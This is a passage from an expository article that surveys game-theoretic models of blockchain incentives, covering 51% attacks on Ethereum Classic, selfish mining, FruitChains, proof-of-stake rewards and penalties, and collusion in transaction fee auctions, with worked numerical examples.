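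Everyone treats the longest chain of blocks as the valid record, which makes double-spending possible. Suppose Ana sells coins to an exchange for $10,000. The exchange waits for a set number of further blocks, called the confirmation window, before it pays her. Meanwhile, she secretly mines a longer chain that leaves out her transfer. When she publishes it, everyone switches to her chain, and she has both the coins and the $10,000. An attacker can reliably replace that many blocks only with more mining power than everyone else combined, which is why this is called a 51% attack.

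### A designer against an attacker

In *Rational Protocol Design* (2013), Garay, Katz and colleagues proposed studying attacks as a game with two players. A designer publishes a protocol. An attacker reads it and chooses how to attack, taking over as many participants as he likes, with a deduction from his payoff for each. The remaining participants follow the protocol by assumption, so the game does not address whether taking part benefits them.

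To measure the attacker's gains, Garay and colleagues imagine an ideal service that does the protocol's job perfectly. They then add a list of permitted breaches, such as revealing a private input or changing a result, and put a price on each. An attack earns the price of a breach only if nobody could reproduce its effects through the ideal service without using that breach. A protocol is attack-payoff secure if

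u(best attack on the protocol) ≤ u(best attack on the ideal service without breaches) + negligible.

Suppose five parties use a protocol that always gives the right answer but keeps their inputs private only while most of them are honest. The inputs are worth $25 to an attacker, and each party costs $10 to corrupt. If he corrupts one or two parties, he learns nothing and loses $10 or $20. If he corrupts three, he learns the inputs but still loses $5. His best choice is to corrupt nobody and earn zero. The designer has made the attacker's participation constraint fail, so the protocol is attack-payoff secure even though he could break it.

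Some tasks have no secure protocol in this sense, but the designer can still limit how much an attacker earns. In one of the paper's protocols, two parties compute a result in a form that neither can read alone, and one of them, chosen at random, learns it first. A corrupt party can profit by quitting only if it learns the result first, which happens half the time. If breaking privacy is worth $50, breaking correctness is worth $40 and corrupting a party costs $10, the attacker earns at most $40/2 − $10 = $10 on average. For some functions, no protocol can lower this limit.

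### Why Bitcoin looked safe

Large groups of miners could combine into a majority, and Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, used the same game to ask why they don't attack Bitcoin. The attacker's utility in their basic model is

u = R × (expected number of his blocks in the record) − c × (expected number of guesses).

Badertscher and colleagues compared every attack with passive mining, in which the attacker follows the rules and publishes each block immediately. His only advantage is that his messages arrive first, so his block wins if someone else finds one at the same moment. They proved that no attack earns noticeably more than the best passive strategy, however large the coalition and whatever the price of a bitcoin. They call this property strong attack-payoff security.

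An attacker who corrupts nobody makes no guesses and adds no blocks, so both terms are zero and he earns nothing. The proof relies on this, because an attacker who would lose money by attacking does better by corrupting nobody. If mining is profitable, he does best by mining passively with all the power he can get. The benchmark for an attack is therefore zero or the profit from honest mining, whichever is higher.

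Strong attack-payoff security does not imply the participation constraint. If electricity became so expensive that every miner lost money, Bitcoin would still have strong attack-payoff security, because attackers would stay away too.

The constraint enters through a separate condition, which Badertscher and colleagues call incentive compatibility. It requires that Bitcoin also be the designer's best choice when the attacker mines passively. The designer's utility is the honest miners' rewards minus their costs, with a huge penalty if the record splits. When pR < c, honest miners lose money on average, and the designer would do better with "a protocol that does nothing". When the reward is far enough above the cost, Bitcoin is the best choice among protocols that produce valid Bitcoin blocks. The paper leaves the range in between open.

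Transaction fees weaken the result. If only one waiting transaction pays a fee and only the attacker knows about it, he will withhold it until he finds a block, instead of passing it on as the rules require. With a majority, he may also gain by replacing other miners' blocks to make sure he collects the fee. Strong attack-payoff security still holds if miners always have enough high-fee transactions to fill each block up to the maximum total reward.

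The model also assumes that miners care about transactions only for their fees. This rules out double-spending, because a double-spender profits as a user of the currency. Avarikioti and colleagues include this model and the 2013 one among those that ignore interactions between the layers of a blockchain system.

### Why honest mining always won

Ethereum Classic, a smaller blockchain that also relied on mining, suffered three 51% attacks in about a month in 2020. The third replaced more than 7,000 blocks, or around two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020). To account for such attacks, *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, 2021) added a payoff F for replacing confirmed blocks. The model still predicted no attacks whenever honest mining was profitable.

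The model's flaw was that it set no limit on how long a miner could keep mining. If a fork pays $5 million and honest mining earns $1,000 a day, honest mining will have earned more after 5,000 days, nearly 14 years. An attacker could also keep mining after the fork, but the definition lets an honest miner mine for even longer. Charging the attacker for equipment doesn't change this, since enough extra mining also covers any fixed cost.

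Badertscher, Lu and Zikas call this problem unbounded incentives. A utility function has it if passive mining can earn more than any polynomial in the security parameter. They prove that every protocol then counts as strongly attack-payoff secure, provided that each attack earns at most a polynomial amount. Making F larger than any polynomial would cause the opposite error, because every 51% attack would then be profitable, although many blockchains have never suffered one.

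Their solution is to assume limited horizons. The block reward R(r) may depend on the time r but never rises, and eventually

p × R(r) < c.

A miner's participation constraint may hold up to some date and then fail. This could happen because the currency loses value, or because the miner is an attacker who plans to stay only for a while. Honest mining therefore has a highest possible payoff, H, which is at least zero because the miner can choose not to mine.

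Let M be the mining profit that the attacker makes on the secret chain, which may be negative, and K the cost of equipment for a majority. The attack is worth more than any passive strategy if

F > H − M + K.

The published theorem subtracts K, but the explanation before it treats equipment as an expense that F has to cover. An attacker who corrupts nobody still earns essentially zero under the new utility, because he has no rewards or expenses and the payoff F is multiplied by the negligible chance that honest miners replace confirmed blocks by accident.

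### Attacking Ethereum Classic

Badertscher, Lu and Zikas applied the model to Ethereum Classic with figures from February 2021. They first assumed that renting one terahash per second of mining power (a trillion guesses a second) cost 1.96 bitcoins a day, or $98,000 at $50,000 per bitcoin. Honest mining with rented machines then loses money, so the best passive strategy is not to mine and H is zero. Renting a majority can still be profitable if the double-spend is large enough, but renting much more than a majority reduces the profit. Miners who own their machines have lower running costs, so the participation constraint may hold for them even though it fails for renters.

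With bitcoin at $22,000, the same rent is about $43,000 a day. The paper compares this with buying machines at $3,000 each and paying about $4 a day for electricity. For someone who plans to mine for only a week, renting is much better, and bought machines cost more than a double-spend would bring in, so someone who wants only to attack and leave will rent. Over 40 weeks, buying is much better for both honest mining and attacking.

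The first of the 2020 attackers did so. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* traced a double-spend of 807,260 coins, worth $5.6 million, to a miner who had paid about $192,000 for rented power. The miner also earned 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $90,000 at the same price. If the machines would have found as many blocks by mining honestly, the choices compare as follows:

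| Choice | Block rewards | Rent | Double-spend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | $90,000 | −$192,000 | $5,600,000 | About $5.5 million |
| Mine honestly with the rented machines | $90,000 | −$192,000 | $0 | −$102,000 |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The attack was far better than either alternative, assuming the miner could sell the coins at that day's price. If the double-spend had been $50,000, the attacker would have lost $52,000, which is better than honest mining with rented machines but worse than staying out. As in the deposit example, an analyst who compared the attack only with honest play would have raised a false alarm. Strong attack-payoff security avoids this because its passive strategies include staying out.

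The same attacker struck again on 6 August. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* reports that this attack lasted about 15 hours and replaced 4,236 blocks. The attacker tried to double-spend about $3.3 million, of which Bitquery traced $1.68 million.

### Making the attacker wait

A longer confirmation window forces the attacker to mine in secret for longer. This deters attacks if mining with a majority eventually loses money, which limited horizons guarantee. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas calculate how much an attacker could mine beyond the honest-majority limit before the attack became worse than honest mining. They then set the window longer than the stretch of blocks that this much mining could put at risk. The resulting protocol is attack-payoff secure against any strategy.

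Bitcoin is not strongly attack-payoff secure, because the passive miner in the definition always delays other people's messages as long as possible. This slows the growth of the chain, so his own rewards arrive later, when they are worth less. He can earn more by deviating in ways that don't threaten confirmed blocks.

The necessary window is shorter when mining power costs more to rent. In slides for a conference talk on the paper, Badertscher, Lu and Zikas estimate that the longest attack on Ethereum Classic that could be profitable would last 24 days if renting 435 million guesses a second costs $0.0001 a second, and 2.1 days at six times that rent.

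In the first 2020 attack, the attacker replaced 3,693 blocks, according to The Block, and lost $102,000, or about $28 a block, before counting the double-spend. At that rate, an exchange would have to wait for about 200,000 blocks to make a $5.6 million double-spend unprofitable, which would take a month at the speed of the second attack. Waiting long enough to deter attackers can therefore drive away honest users, since few customers would want to use an exchange that took so long to accept a deposit.

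### Rewards that others have to recognise

A miner can spend a block reward only if other people's copies of the blockchain include it. Kiayias and Stouka therefore call rewards virtual payoffs, and calculate a coalition's utility separately from the viewpoint of each participant outside it. Their definition compares two independent runs of the protocol, one in which the coalition deviates and one in which it is honest. The protocol is a coalition-safe equilibrium with virtual payoffs if, with overwhelming probability,

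U_max(deviate) ≤ U_min(honest) + ε × |U_min(honest)| + ε′.

U_max is the coalition's utility according to the outsider whose copy is most favourable to it, and U_min is its utility according to the least favourable copy. The constants ε and ε′ are small allowances. Using U_max on one side and U_min on the other prevents a coalition from gaining by making people disagree about what it has earned.

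The condition also covers deviations that lose money on average but have a small chance of a large gain. Suppose a deviation costs $100 and has a 1% chance of winning $5,000, while honest play earns zero. The deviation loses $50 on average, so it doesn't violate a coalition-resistant equilibrium, but it does violate Kiayias and Stouka's condition because a 1% chance of a large gain is not negligible.

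They consider four ways to measure utility. A coalition that never makes a guess gets zero under all of them, so the argument from the deposit example applies to each. But only one of the four measures shows whether mining loses money. Suppose ten equal miners each spend $100 on electricity and together earn only $500 in block rewards. A coalition of three then gets:

| Measure of utility | Mines honestly | Never mines |
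|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $150 | $0 |
| Rewards minus costs | −$150 | $0 |
| Share of all rewards | 30% | 0% |
| Share of all rewards minus share of all costs | 0% | 0% |

Rewards and shares of rewards can't be negative, so by those measures honest mining is always at least as good as staying out. The last measure compares the coalition's results with everyone else's, so it doesn't reflect a loss that all miners share. Only rewards minus costs gives a participation constraint in money, and Kiayias and Stouka's theorems for that measure assume that the block reward covers the cost of mining.

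Those theorems cover a coalition that never mines, but not one that switches off its machines halfway through. They assume the coalition fixes its spending per round at the start, as under a rental contract. If it could drop out, it would keep the rewards it had already earned and avoid later costs. This would be worthwhile if mining had become unprofitable, but the measures that ignore costs would show no benefit from stopping.

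### An amount or a share

The choice of measure also determines whether coalitions gain by attacking other miners' rewards. In an attack called selfish mining, a coalition keeps a new block secret until an honest miner finds a competing one. The coalition then publishes its own block first, and everyone discards the honest miner's.

Suppose miners find 300 blocks in a week, and a coalition with a third of the mining power finds 100 of them. If each coalition block displaces one honest block, the final chain contains 100 blocks from each side. The coalition still earns 100 rewards, but its share of the total rises from a third to a half. Kiayias and Stouka prove that Bitcoin is an equilibrium against coalitions of up to n − 1 of the n miners if they care about the amount they earn, whether or not costs are subtracted. It is not an equilibrium if they care about their share.

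The first result depends on the puzzle's difficulty staying the same, which the 2018 analysis of Bitcoin also assumes. But Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks arriving at a steady rate. After the attack, the chain grows by only 200 blocks a week, so Bitcoin makes the puzzles easier until the chain grows by 300 again. The coalition then earns 150 rewards a week for the same expense. With adjustable difficulty, a larger share of the rewards soon becomes a larger number of rewards, so Bitcoin is not an equilibrium under either measure.

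FruitChains, which Rafael Pass and Elaine Shi designed in 2017, makes it harder to take rewards from others. Each guess can produce either a block or a "fruit", which is easier to find. Blocks list recent fruits, and miners earn rewards only for fruits. If a coalition displaces an honest miner's block, a later block can still include the fruits that it listed. The largest coalitions that each protocol can withstand are:

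| Protocol | Coalition wants a larger amount | Coalition wants a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, fixed difficulty | n − 1 miners | Not an equilibrium |
| Bitcoin, adjustable difficulty | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| FruitChains, fixed difficulty | n − 1 miners | Fewer than n/2 miners |

The number of guesses a coalition can make limits how many fruits it can find, and it receives the rewards for almost all of them by being honest. It therefore has almost nothing to gain in absolute terms by deviating, even if it includes every miner but one. However, a majority coalition can increase its share of the rewards by building the longest chain alone and leaving out everyone else's fruits. With 60% of the computing power, it could raise its share to 100% without finding any more fruits.

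The model behind these results includes only mining rewards and costs. It has no payoff for double-spending, so the n − 1 bound doesn't mean that a coalition of that size would refrain from it.

FruitChains also needs a long confirmation window to divide rewards fairly. Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting*, put the necessary wait at a few days. They calculate that with more practical windows, such as ten blocks, a miner with 38% of the mining power can take more than half of all rewards under either Bitcoin or FruitChains. Their scheme divides the reward at each position in the chain according to how much work each miner has done, including work on puzzles easier than a full block. If the protocol can measure mining power accurately, the same miner gets 38% of the rewards. Measuring it more accurately requires recording more solutions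 to these easier puzzles on the blockchain, which takes up storage.

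## Paying validators to take part

Proof of stake replaces mining with deposits. People called validators lock up a stake in the blockchain's currency. The protocol randomly assigns them tasks, such as proposing or checking a block, and pays or fines them afterward. Ethereum switched to this system in September 2022. A miner who turns off the machines earns nothing and pays nothing. A proof-of-stake protocol, however, has a list of its validators and holds their stakes, so it can pay idle validators or fine them heavily.

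### Three ways to pay

*Blockchain Participation Games* (Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis, 2023) compares several payment rules in a game where people first decide whether to join. Joining costs α, which covers running the software. Each participant then gets a task with probability q, independently of the others, and doing it costs β. The round succeeds if at least k people complete their tasks, and the protocol pays only if the round succeeds.

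Staying out is one of the choices in this game, so the equilibrium condition includes the participation constraint. Staying out is worth zero to people who care only about the reward, but it can be worth more to those who also benefit from a working blockchain, as it was for the town protected by its neighbour's flood barrier.

The simplest rule pays r for each completed task. Joining and working is then worthwhile if

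q × r × Pr[at least k − 1 others complete tasks] ≥ α + qβ.

Suppose there are six potential validators, each gets a task half the time, and two completed tasks are enough. Joining costs $2, a task costs $3, and the reward is $10. If all six join and work, a validator who does her task gets paid unless none of the other five gets one, which happens 1 time in 32. Her expected profit is 0.5 × $10 × 31/32 − $2 − $1.50 = $1.34, so full participation is an equilibrium.

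Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because one person can't complete two tasks and would only lose money. Chaidos and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no other equilibrium exists when everyone has the same chance of a task, cares only about the reward and doesn't randomise. They argue that any k people could escape the empty equilibrium by joining together, but here, on average, two people would each lose $1, while three would each gain 25 cents.

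If people have different chances of getting a task, some may join while others stay out. In an example from the paper, two large stakeholders each get a task half the time and two small ones a quarter of the time. Joining costs 1, the reward is 5, and the round needs two completed tasks. If only the large stakeholders join, each expects to gain 0.25. If one small stakeholder also joined, it would expect to lose about 0.06, but if both did, each would expect to gain about 0.02. Whether the participation constraint holds for one small stakeholder therefore depends on whether the other joins.

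### Paying people who skip their tasks

Keeping track of who did the work can take a lot of resources. Some cryptographic methods prove that enough people signed a message without listing them all, which saves space but prevents the protocol from paying only those who signed. Chaidos and colleagues therefore consider paying everyone who gets a task, or everyone who joins, whenever the round succeeds. They cite the blockchain Algorand, whose staking rewards until April 2022 also went to people who might not have been participating fully.

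If the protocol pays everyone who gets a task, a validator's only reason to do hers is that the round might otherwise fail. This happens when exactly k − 1 others complete tasks, so she works if

r × Pr[exactly k − 1 others complete tasks] ≥ β.

Suppose four of the six validators plan to work. The chance that exactly one of a worker's three colleagues gets a task is 3/8, so doing her own task is worth $3.75 to her and costs $3. For a fifth worker, the chance would be 1/4 and the benefit only $2.50. Four validators therefore work, and the other two join but skip their tasks. The same split is an equilibrium if the protocol pays everyone who joins:

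| | Pay for completed tasks | Pay everyone who gets a task | Pay everyone who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators who work | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Worker's expected profit | $1.34 | $0.88 | $3.38 |
| Idle validator's expected profit | −$2.00 | $1.44 | $4.88 |
| Chance of success | 89% | 69% | 69% |
| Protocol's cost per success | $32.63 | $35.45 | $60.00 |

The participation constraint holds whether the protocol pays only for completed tasks, pays everyone who gets a task, or pays everyone who joins, but under the last two rules an idle validator earns more than one who works. If the protocol pays everyone who gets a task, the reward has to be at least $19.20 before all six validators will work. If it pays only for completed tasks, $7.23 is enough. Paying everyone who joins also rewards people for joining under several names, as in the deposit example.

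Chaidos and colleagues find it encouraging that most people work even when the protocol can't identify idlers. In their larger example, 60 people each get a task with probability 0.3, the round needs 13 completed tasks to succeed, and the reward is about ten times each cost. In equilibrium, 48 people work and 12 are idle, but the round succeeds only about 72% of the time, compared with 94% if everyone worked.

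### Preparing before the tasks are known

Some validators have to prepare before they know whether they will get a task, for example by reserving computing power. *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (Zhang, 2026) models three choices for each person: stay out, register and do nothing, or register and prepare. Registering costs α and preparing costs a further β, even if no task arrives. Anyone who prepares must complete a task if they get one. After a successful round, the protocol pays r₁ to everyone who registered and a further r₂ for each completed task.

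If people care only about the rewards, it is an equilibrium for everyone to prepare when two conditions hold:

- preparing is at least as good as staying out: α + β ≤ r₁S + q r₂W;
- preparing is at least as good as registering and doing nothing: β ≤ q(r₂W + r₁M).

S is the chance of success when everyone prepares, and W is the same chance for someone who already knows she has a task. M is the chance that exactly k − 1 of the others get tasks, so that her own task decides the outcome. As the group grows, S and W approach one and M approaches zero, so the first condition, which is the participation constraint, becomes α + β ≤ r₁ + q r₂, and the second becomes β ≤ q r₂. In a large group, a registration reward therefore encourages people to join but gives them almost no reason to prepare.

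Suppose preparing costs $1.50 in the six-validator example, the same as the average task cost before. The protocol must pay at least 6 × $3.50 = $21 per round to have everyone prepare. It can do this by paying $7.23 per completed task and nothing for registration, or it can shift some of the money to a registration reward of up to $2.46 without changing the total. At $2.46, an idle registrant breaks even, because the other five succeed with probability 26/32 and the expected reward of $2.46 × 26/32 = $2 equals the cost of registering. If the registration reward were higher and the total stayed the same, being idle would pay more than preparing. In Zhang's cheapest schemes, as in a well-designed deposit contract, being idle is therefore worth at most zero.

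Zhang also calculates how many people must prepare before others can be idle in equilibrium. If k is at least 2 and people care only about the rewards, the minimum is

(k − 1) + (k − 1)(1 − q)(r₁ + r₂) / (q r₁).

In the example this equals 2 + r₂/r₁. If the task reward is more than three times the registration reward, at least six people must prepare, so nobody is left to be idle. Even when the minimum is reached, the costs must still fall within the right range.

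When a working blockchain is worth v to everyone, some people may prepare while others stay out and enjoy the result. With k of at least 2 and equal chances of a task, this split requires qv > (1 − q)r₁. If chances differ and (1 − qᵢ)r₁ ≥ qᵢv for every person i, then in any equilibrium with such a split, everyone whose chance of a task is above some cutoff prepares and everyone below it stays out.

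Registration rewards can reverse this order. In one of Zhang's examples, where a single completed task is enough, the person with a 50% chance of a task is idle and expects a profit of 0.37, while the person with a 40% chance prepares and expects 0.01.

Registration rewards can still save money when participants have different chances of getting a task. Suppose one person gets a task a third of the time and another two-thirds of the time, one completed task is enough, registering costs 2 and preparing costs 3. With only a task reward, the protocol must pay 15 per task to attract the first person, which overpays the second. Zhang's best scheme pays 3 for registration and 8 per task, and lowers the expected cost per round from 15 to about 12.67. The registration reward is again capped at the level where the first person would get exactly zero by being idle.

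If preparing is each person's best choice when everyone else prepares, no coalition can gain by choosing differently. A coalition that stops preparing can only lower the chance of success, so none of its members does better than they would by deviating alone. Zhang uses this argument to rule out deviations that benefit every member, but it also shows that the members' total payoff can't rise. The model fixes the list of eligible people in advance, so it doesn't cover a coalition that adds false names.

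### Paying in proportion to stake

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2022), in *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, ask whether self-interest leads parties to particular kinds of misconduct. In their model, all parties start out honest, then switch one at a time to their best response if the gain exceeds a small threshold. A protocol is compliant with respect to a kind of misconduct if no sequence of such switches leads to it.

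One kind is abstaining, which in this paper means keeping a stake but doing no work. Karakostas and colleagues consider a rule that divides a fixed reward in proportion to stake, as long as someone produces at least one block. If work costs nothing, honesty is very nearly an equilibrium because a party's behaviour hardly affects its pay. If work has a significant cost, a party gains by abstaining whenever

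cost of working > (party's reward) × (increase in the chance that nobody produces a block).

Suppose Ana holds 1% of the stake, the total reward is $10,000 and working costs her $20. If other people are almost certain to produce a block, her choices are worth:

| Ana's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stake and work | $80 |
| Stake and be idle | $100 |
| Stay out | $0 |

The participation constraint holds easily, but Ana gains $20 by staying idle. She would have a reason to work only if her absence raised the chance that no block is produced by more than 20 percentage points. A party with two-thirds of the stake might stop the blockchain by staying idle, but a party with a quarter would not stop Ouroboros, one of the protocols in the paper. Karakostas and colleagues prove that once there are enough parties, at least one is small enough to gain by abstaining.

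Because pay depends on stake and not on work, a validator can collect her whole reward without working. She can't collect more by splitting her stake among false names, since her total share stays the same.

Rewarding validators for blocks that end up in the final chain ties their pay more closely to their work. With these rewards, protocols that let only one validator produce a block at a time are compliant if the network delivers every message on time, but not if it can lose messages. Compliance here also rules out a second kind of misconduct, producing conflicting blocks.

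### Fining validators for being idle

Ethereum validators forgo a payment if they fail to propose a block or vote on one when it is their turn, according to Ethereum's official guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*. They also pay a penalty for votes that are missing, late or wrong, according to *Part 2* of Ben Edgington's handbook at eth2book.info.

The penalties increase during an inactivity leak, an emergency in which Ethereum can't finalise blocks. Finalising a block requires votes from validators who hold two-thirds of the stake, which is impossible if more than a third of the stake is offline. During a leak, inactive validators pay an extra penalty that, according to eth2book.info, can grow with the square of time, so a validator who stays offline twice as long can lose about four times as much. Even active validators get no rewards for voting on blocks until the leak ends.

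Because a validator's voting power depends on its balance, these penalties shift power towards the validators who remain active. Suppose validators with 40% of the stake go offline. The other validators reach a two-thirds majority once the absent ones have lost a quarter of their stake, leaving them with 30% of the original total.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden argue in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that penalising inactivity also makes it possible to punish attackers without hurting honest validators. Suppose two groups each hold half of the stake, and the first group attacks. Its members pretend that they never heard from the second group, confirm conflicting transactions among themselves and publish them later. If the protocol has to keep working while honest validators are offline, newcomers can't tell which group was honest. A rule that confiscated the first group's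 stake would also confiscate it if the second group had attacked and the first had been honest.

Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this problem when honest validators may be inactive and an attacker can control half of the resources. If honest validators are always active and messages arrive within a known time, a proof-of-stake protocol can punish any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. They interpret the inactivity leak as a way to enforce the assumption that honest validators are always active. The theorem supports having some penalty for inactivity but does not determine how large it should be.

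Similar reasoning supports a delay before validators can withdraw their stake. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with a third of the stake can get two groups of honest validators to confirm conflicting transactions, then sell its stake before either group finds out. Budish and colleagues therefore defend Ethereum's long withdrawal delay, which should roughly match the time honest validators need to contact each other by other means.

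### Deciding whether to join

Fines for idleness apply only to people who have joined, so they don't lower the value of staying out. But they do make it necessary to judge the participation constraint at entry, because a validator can't return to the outside option immediately. Suppose Chloe considers staking $20,000 and working for T months. With a withdrawal delay of L months, joining is worthwhile if

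expected rewards − running costs − expected fines − interest lost over T + L months ≥ 0.

Suppose she would earn $80 a month, pay $20 in running costs and give up $50 in interest. Her money would also be locked up for a month after she stopped working, without earning rewards. The payoffs for a year of service, if she is never offline by accident, are:

| Chloe's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stay out | $0 |
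| Join and work | 12 × $10 − $50 = $70 |
| Join and be idle, with a fine of $80 a month | −12 × $130 − $50 = −$1,610 |

The validator makes a $10 profit for each month of work, but she must stay for at least five months to cover the interest she loses during the withdrawal delay. If she plans to leave after three months, she is better off not joining.

If the reward falls to $60 after Chloe has joined, she loses $10 a month by working and $130 by being idle, so working is still much better. She can't avoid a loss by leaving, because that costs her $50. As with the deposit contract that fined idle workers, honesty remains an equilibrium among those who have already joined, but no newcomer would accept these terms.

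Honest validators must also allow for accidental fines. Karakostas and colleagues warn that the risk of losing money can keep people from joining. It can also discourage those who do join from running a backup machine, because two copies online at the same time may sign conflicting blocks, which can itself be penalized.

The participation constraint also affects how much money protects the blockchain. Budish and colleagues expect people to keep joining until the last validator to join breaks even. If the protocol pays $1 million a year in total and validators could earn 4% elsewhere, with no other costs, they will stake $25 million. If they also expect to lose 1% of their stake a year to accidental fines, the total falls to $20 million.

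### Attracting one anonymous participant

Some tasks need only one person. A service that processes transactions in batches, for example, may need somebody to compute a proof that a batch is valid. Suppose five people could each produce the proof at a cost of $1, while the service would have to spend $10 to do it itself. The cheapest solution is to choose one of the five and promise that person $1.

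On Ethereum's research forum, maryam and mike (2025), in *On incentivizing anonymous participation*, ask what happens if the payment rule must treat everyone alike. They consider equilibria in which all n people join with the same probability p, and a lottery that pays a prize x to one randomly chosen participant. People are willing to randomise only if joining is worth exactly zero. The expected prize money must therefore equal the total that people expect to spend on joining:

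x × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] = np.

If the service loses c when nobody joins, its expected cost is

c(1 − p)ⁿ + np.

Suppose a service needs at least one of n people to take part, taking part costs each person $1, and the service loses c if nobody joins. Its expected cost, including both the prize and that possible loss, is lowest when each person joins with probability p = 1 − c^(−1/(n−1)). With five people and c = $10, the best prize is $2.32. Each person then joins with probability 44%, and the chance that nobody joins is 5.6%. The expected cost is $2.75, compared with $1 if the service could choose someone in advance and $5 if it paid all five. As the number of people grows, the expected cost approaches 1 + ln c, or about $3.30. The service can therefore set a nearly optimal prize without knowing how many people might join.

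Because of the participation constraint, no other anonymous rule is cheaper in an equilibrium of this kind. On average np people join, and each must expect at least $1, so the service has to pay at least np, which is exactly what the lottery pays. Splitting the prize equally among the participants would cost the same and expose each of them to less risk.

The lottery satisfies the participation constraint when people decide whether to join, but not ex post, because everyone who joins and loses ends up $1 poorer. Entering under several names doesn't help as long as each entry costs $1, because each extra entry adds less than $1 to a person's expected winnings.

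The five people could also coordinate. If the service split a $1 prize equally among all participants, one person could publicly commit to joining, and the others would stay out because joining would earn them at most 50 cents each. This would cost the service as little as choosing someone itself, but the five would have to agree on who commits first.

The same method works when a protocol needs more participants. In another example from the post, 100 people can each join at a cost of $1, and the protocol suffers a loss if fewer than half do. If the loss is below about $61, the protocol should offer no prize and accept the loss. At about $61, the best prize jumps from zero to $58, because a small prize would cost money without attracting enough people to prevent the loss.

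## Auctioning block space: why colluders need a reason to join

Miners and validators also earn fees from the users whose transactions they record. Space in a block is limited, so a blockchain needs a transaction fee mechanism, a set of rules for which transactions go in and what their senders pay. Each user submits a bid, and whoever builds the next block acts as the auctioneer. Researchers call this person the miner, even on proof-of-stake blockchains.

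Myerson assumed that the seller follows the rules of his own auction, but a miner can leave out bids, add fake ones or make a deal with a bidder. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, therefore divide the auctioneer's job in two. The miner selects bids for the block, and the blockchain then applies fixed rules that determine which of them win, what the winners pay and how much of that money goes to the miner. The blockchain burns (destroys) the rest.

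Researchers usually want four things from such a mechanism:

- **Participation:** a user whose transaction doesn't go through pays nothing, and nobody pays more than they bid.
- **User honesty:** users do best to bid their true values, whatever the others bid.
- **Miner honesty:** the miner can't gain by ignoring the selection rule or adding fake bids.
- **Resistance to side contracts:** no coalition of the miner and up to c users can raise its total utility by deviating.

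Chung and Shi state the participation constraint as an assumption about payments. In *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) call it individual rationality and make it part of the payment rule. The constraint is ex post, meaning no honest user may lose money in any outcome, but they note that their results also hold if it is met only on average.

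When blocks have room for everyone, a simple mechanism meets all four requirements. The blockchain sets a price, say $2, confirms every transaction that bids at least that much, and burns the payments. The miner earns nothing from fees, so neither fake bids nor side contracts can raise his income. Ethereum's fee rule, EIP-1559, works roughly like this when there is no congestion. When a block is too small for all the eligible transactions, EIP-1559 works more like a first-price auction, and users gain by bidding less than their true values. Chung and colleagues found that about 2.3% of Ethereum blocks in early 2024 were full.

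### Why the miner earns nothing

Chung and Shi proved that if users are honest and the miner can't gain by colluding with even one of them, the miner's income from fees must be zero. For mechanisms that don't use randomness, the proof has three steps:

1. Fix everyone else's bids. Ana wins if she bids at least some threshold p, and then pays p. If she changes her bid without crossing the threshold, her own utility stays the same. The miner's income must stay the same too, or the two of them could gain by agreeing on a different bid.
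2. The miner's income can't jump at the threshold either. Suppose it rose by $1 when Ana's bid reached p. If her true value were one cent below p, she could bid p and lose one cent while the miner gained $1. A jump in the other direction would give them a reason to lower her bid.
3. Ana's bid therefore has no effect on the miner's income, and neither does anyone else's. Lower all the bids to zero, one at a time, and his income never changes. At the end nobody pays anything, so it must have been zero from the start.

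The last step relies on the participation constraint. If a blockchain could tax every user $1, whatever they bid, and give the money to the miner, the miner would have a positive income that didn't depend on anyone's bid. But users who valued their transactions at less than $1 would lose money.

The miner also has a participation constraint, since he won't build blocks at a loss. Chung and Shi leave it out of the model because miners also receive a fixed reward for each block, regardless of the bids.

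When space is limited, the only mechanism that meets both conditions never confirms a transaction. Suppose a block has one slot, and a user who bid $8 with no rivals would win it. Now suppose Ana and Ben each value the slot at $9 and bid that amount. At most one of them can win, so suppose Ben loses. The miner can ignore Ana's bid and have Ben bid $8, so that Ben wins and gains at least $1. The miner loses nothing, because he never earns anything from fees. Chung and Shi extend both results to mechanisms that use randomness.

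Chung and colleagues consider a weaker form of collusion resistance that Tim Roughgarden proposed earlier. It requires only that the miner and all the users together can't raise their total utility above what some agreed way of bidding gives them. One user's gain at another's expense cancels out of this total, so the condition only prevents the group from taking money from the protocol. They prove that when block space is limited, no mechanism in which users are supposed to bid their true values can meet even this condition and also make honesty the best choice for each user and the miner, unless it never confirms anything.

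### A second-price auction

An ordinary second-price auction without burning shows why the miner's honesty matters for that result. The slot goes to the user who values it most, and no money leaves the group, so the miner and users together have nothing to gain by deviating. Users also do best by bidding honestly. But the miner can raise the price by submitting a fake bid or paying a losing bidder to bid higher.

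Suppose one slot is for sale, worth $10 to Ana and $8 to Ben. The miner puts both bids in the block, and the higher bidder wins and pays him the lower bid. The payoffs, before any side payments, are:

| | Ana | Ben | Miner | Ben and the miner together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | $2 | $0 | $8 | $8 |
| Ben bids $9.99 | $0.01 | $0 | $9.99 | $9.99 |
| Ben bids $14 | $0 | −$2 | $10 | $8 |

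By bidding just under $10, Ben raises the miner's income by $1.99, which the two of them can share. They have to know Ana's bid to gain this much. In the usual model they do, because a coalition sees everyone else's bids before choosing its own.

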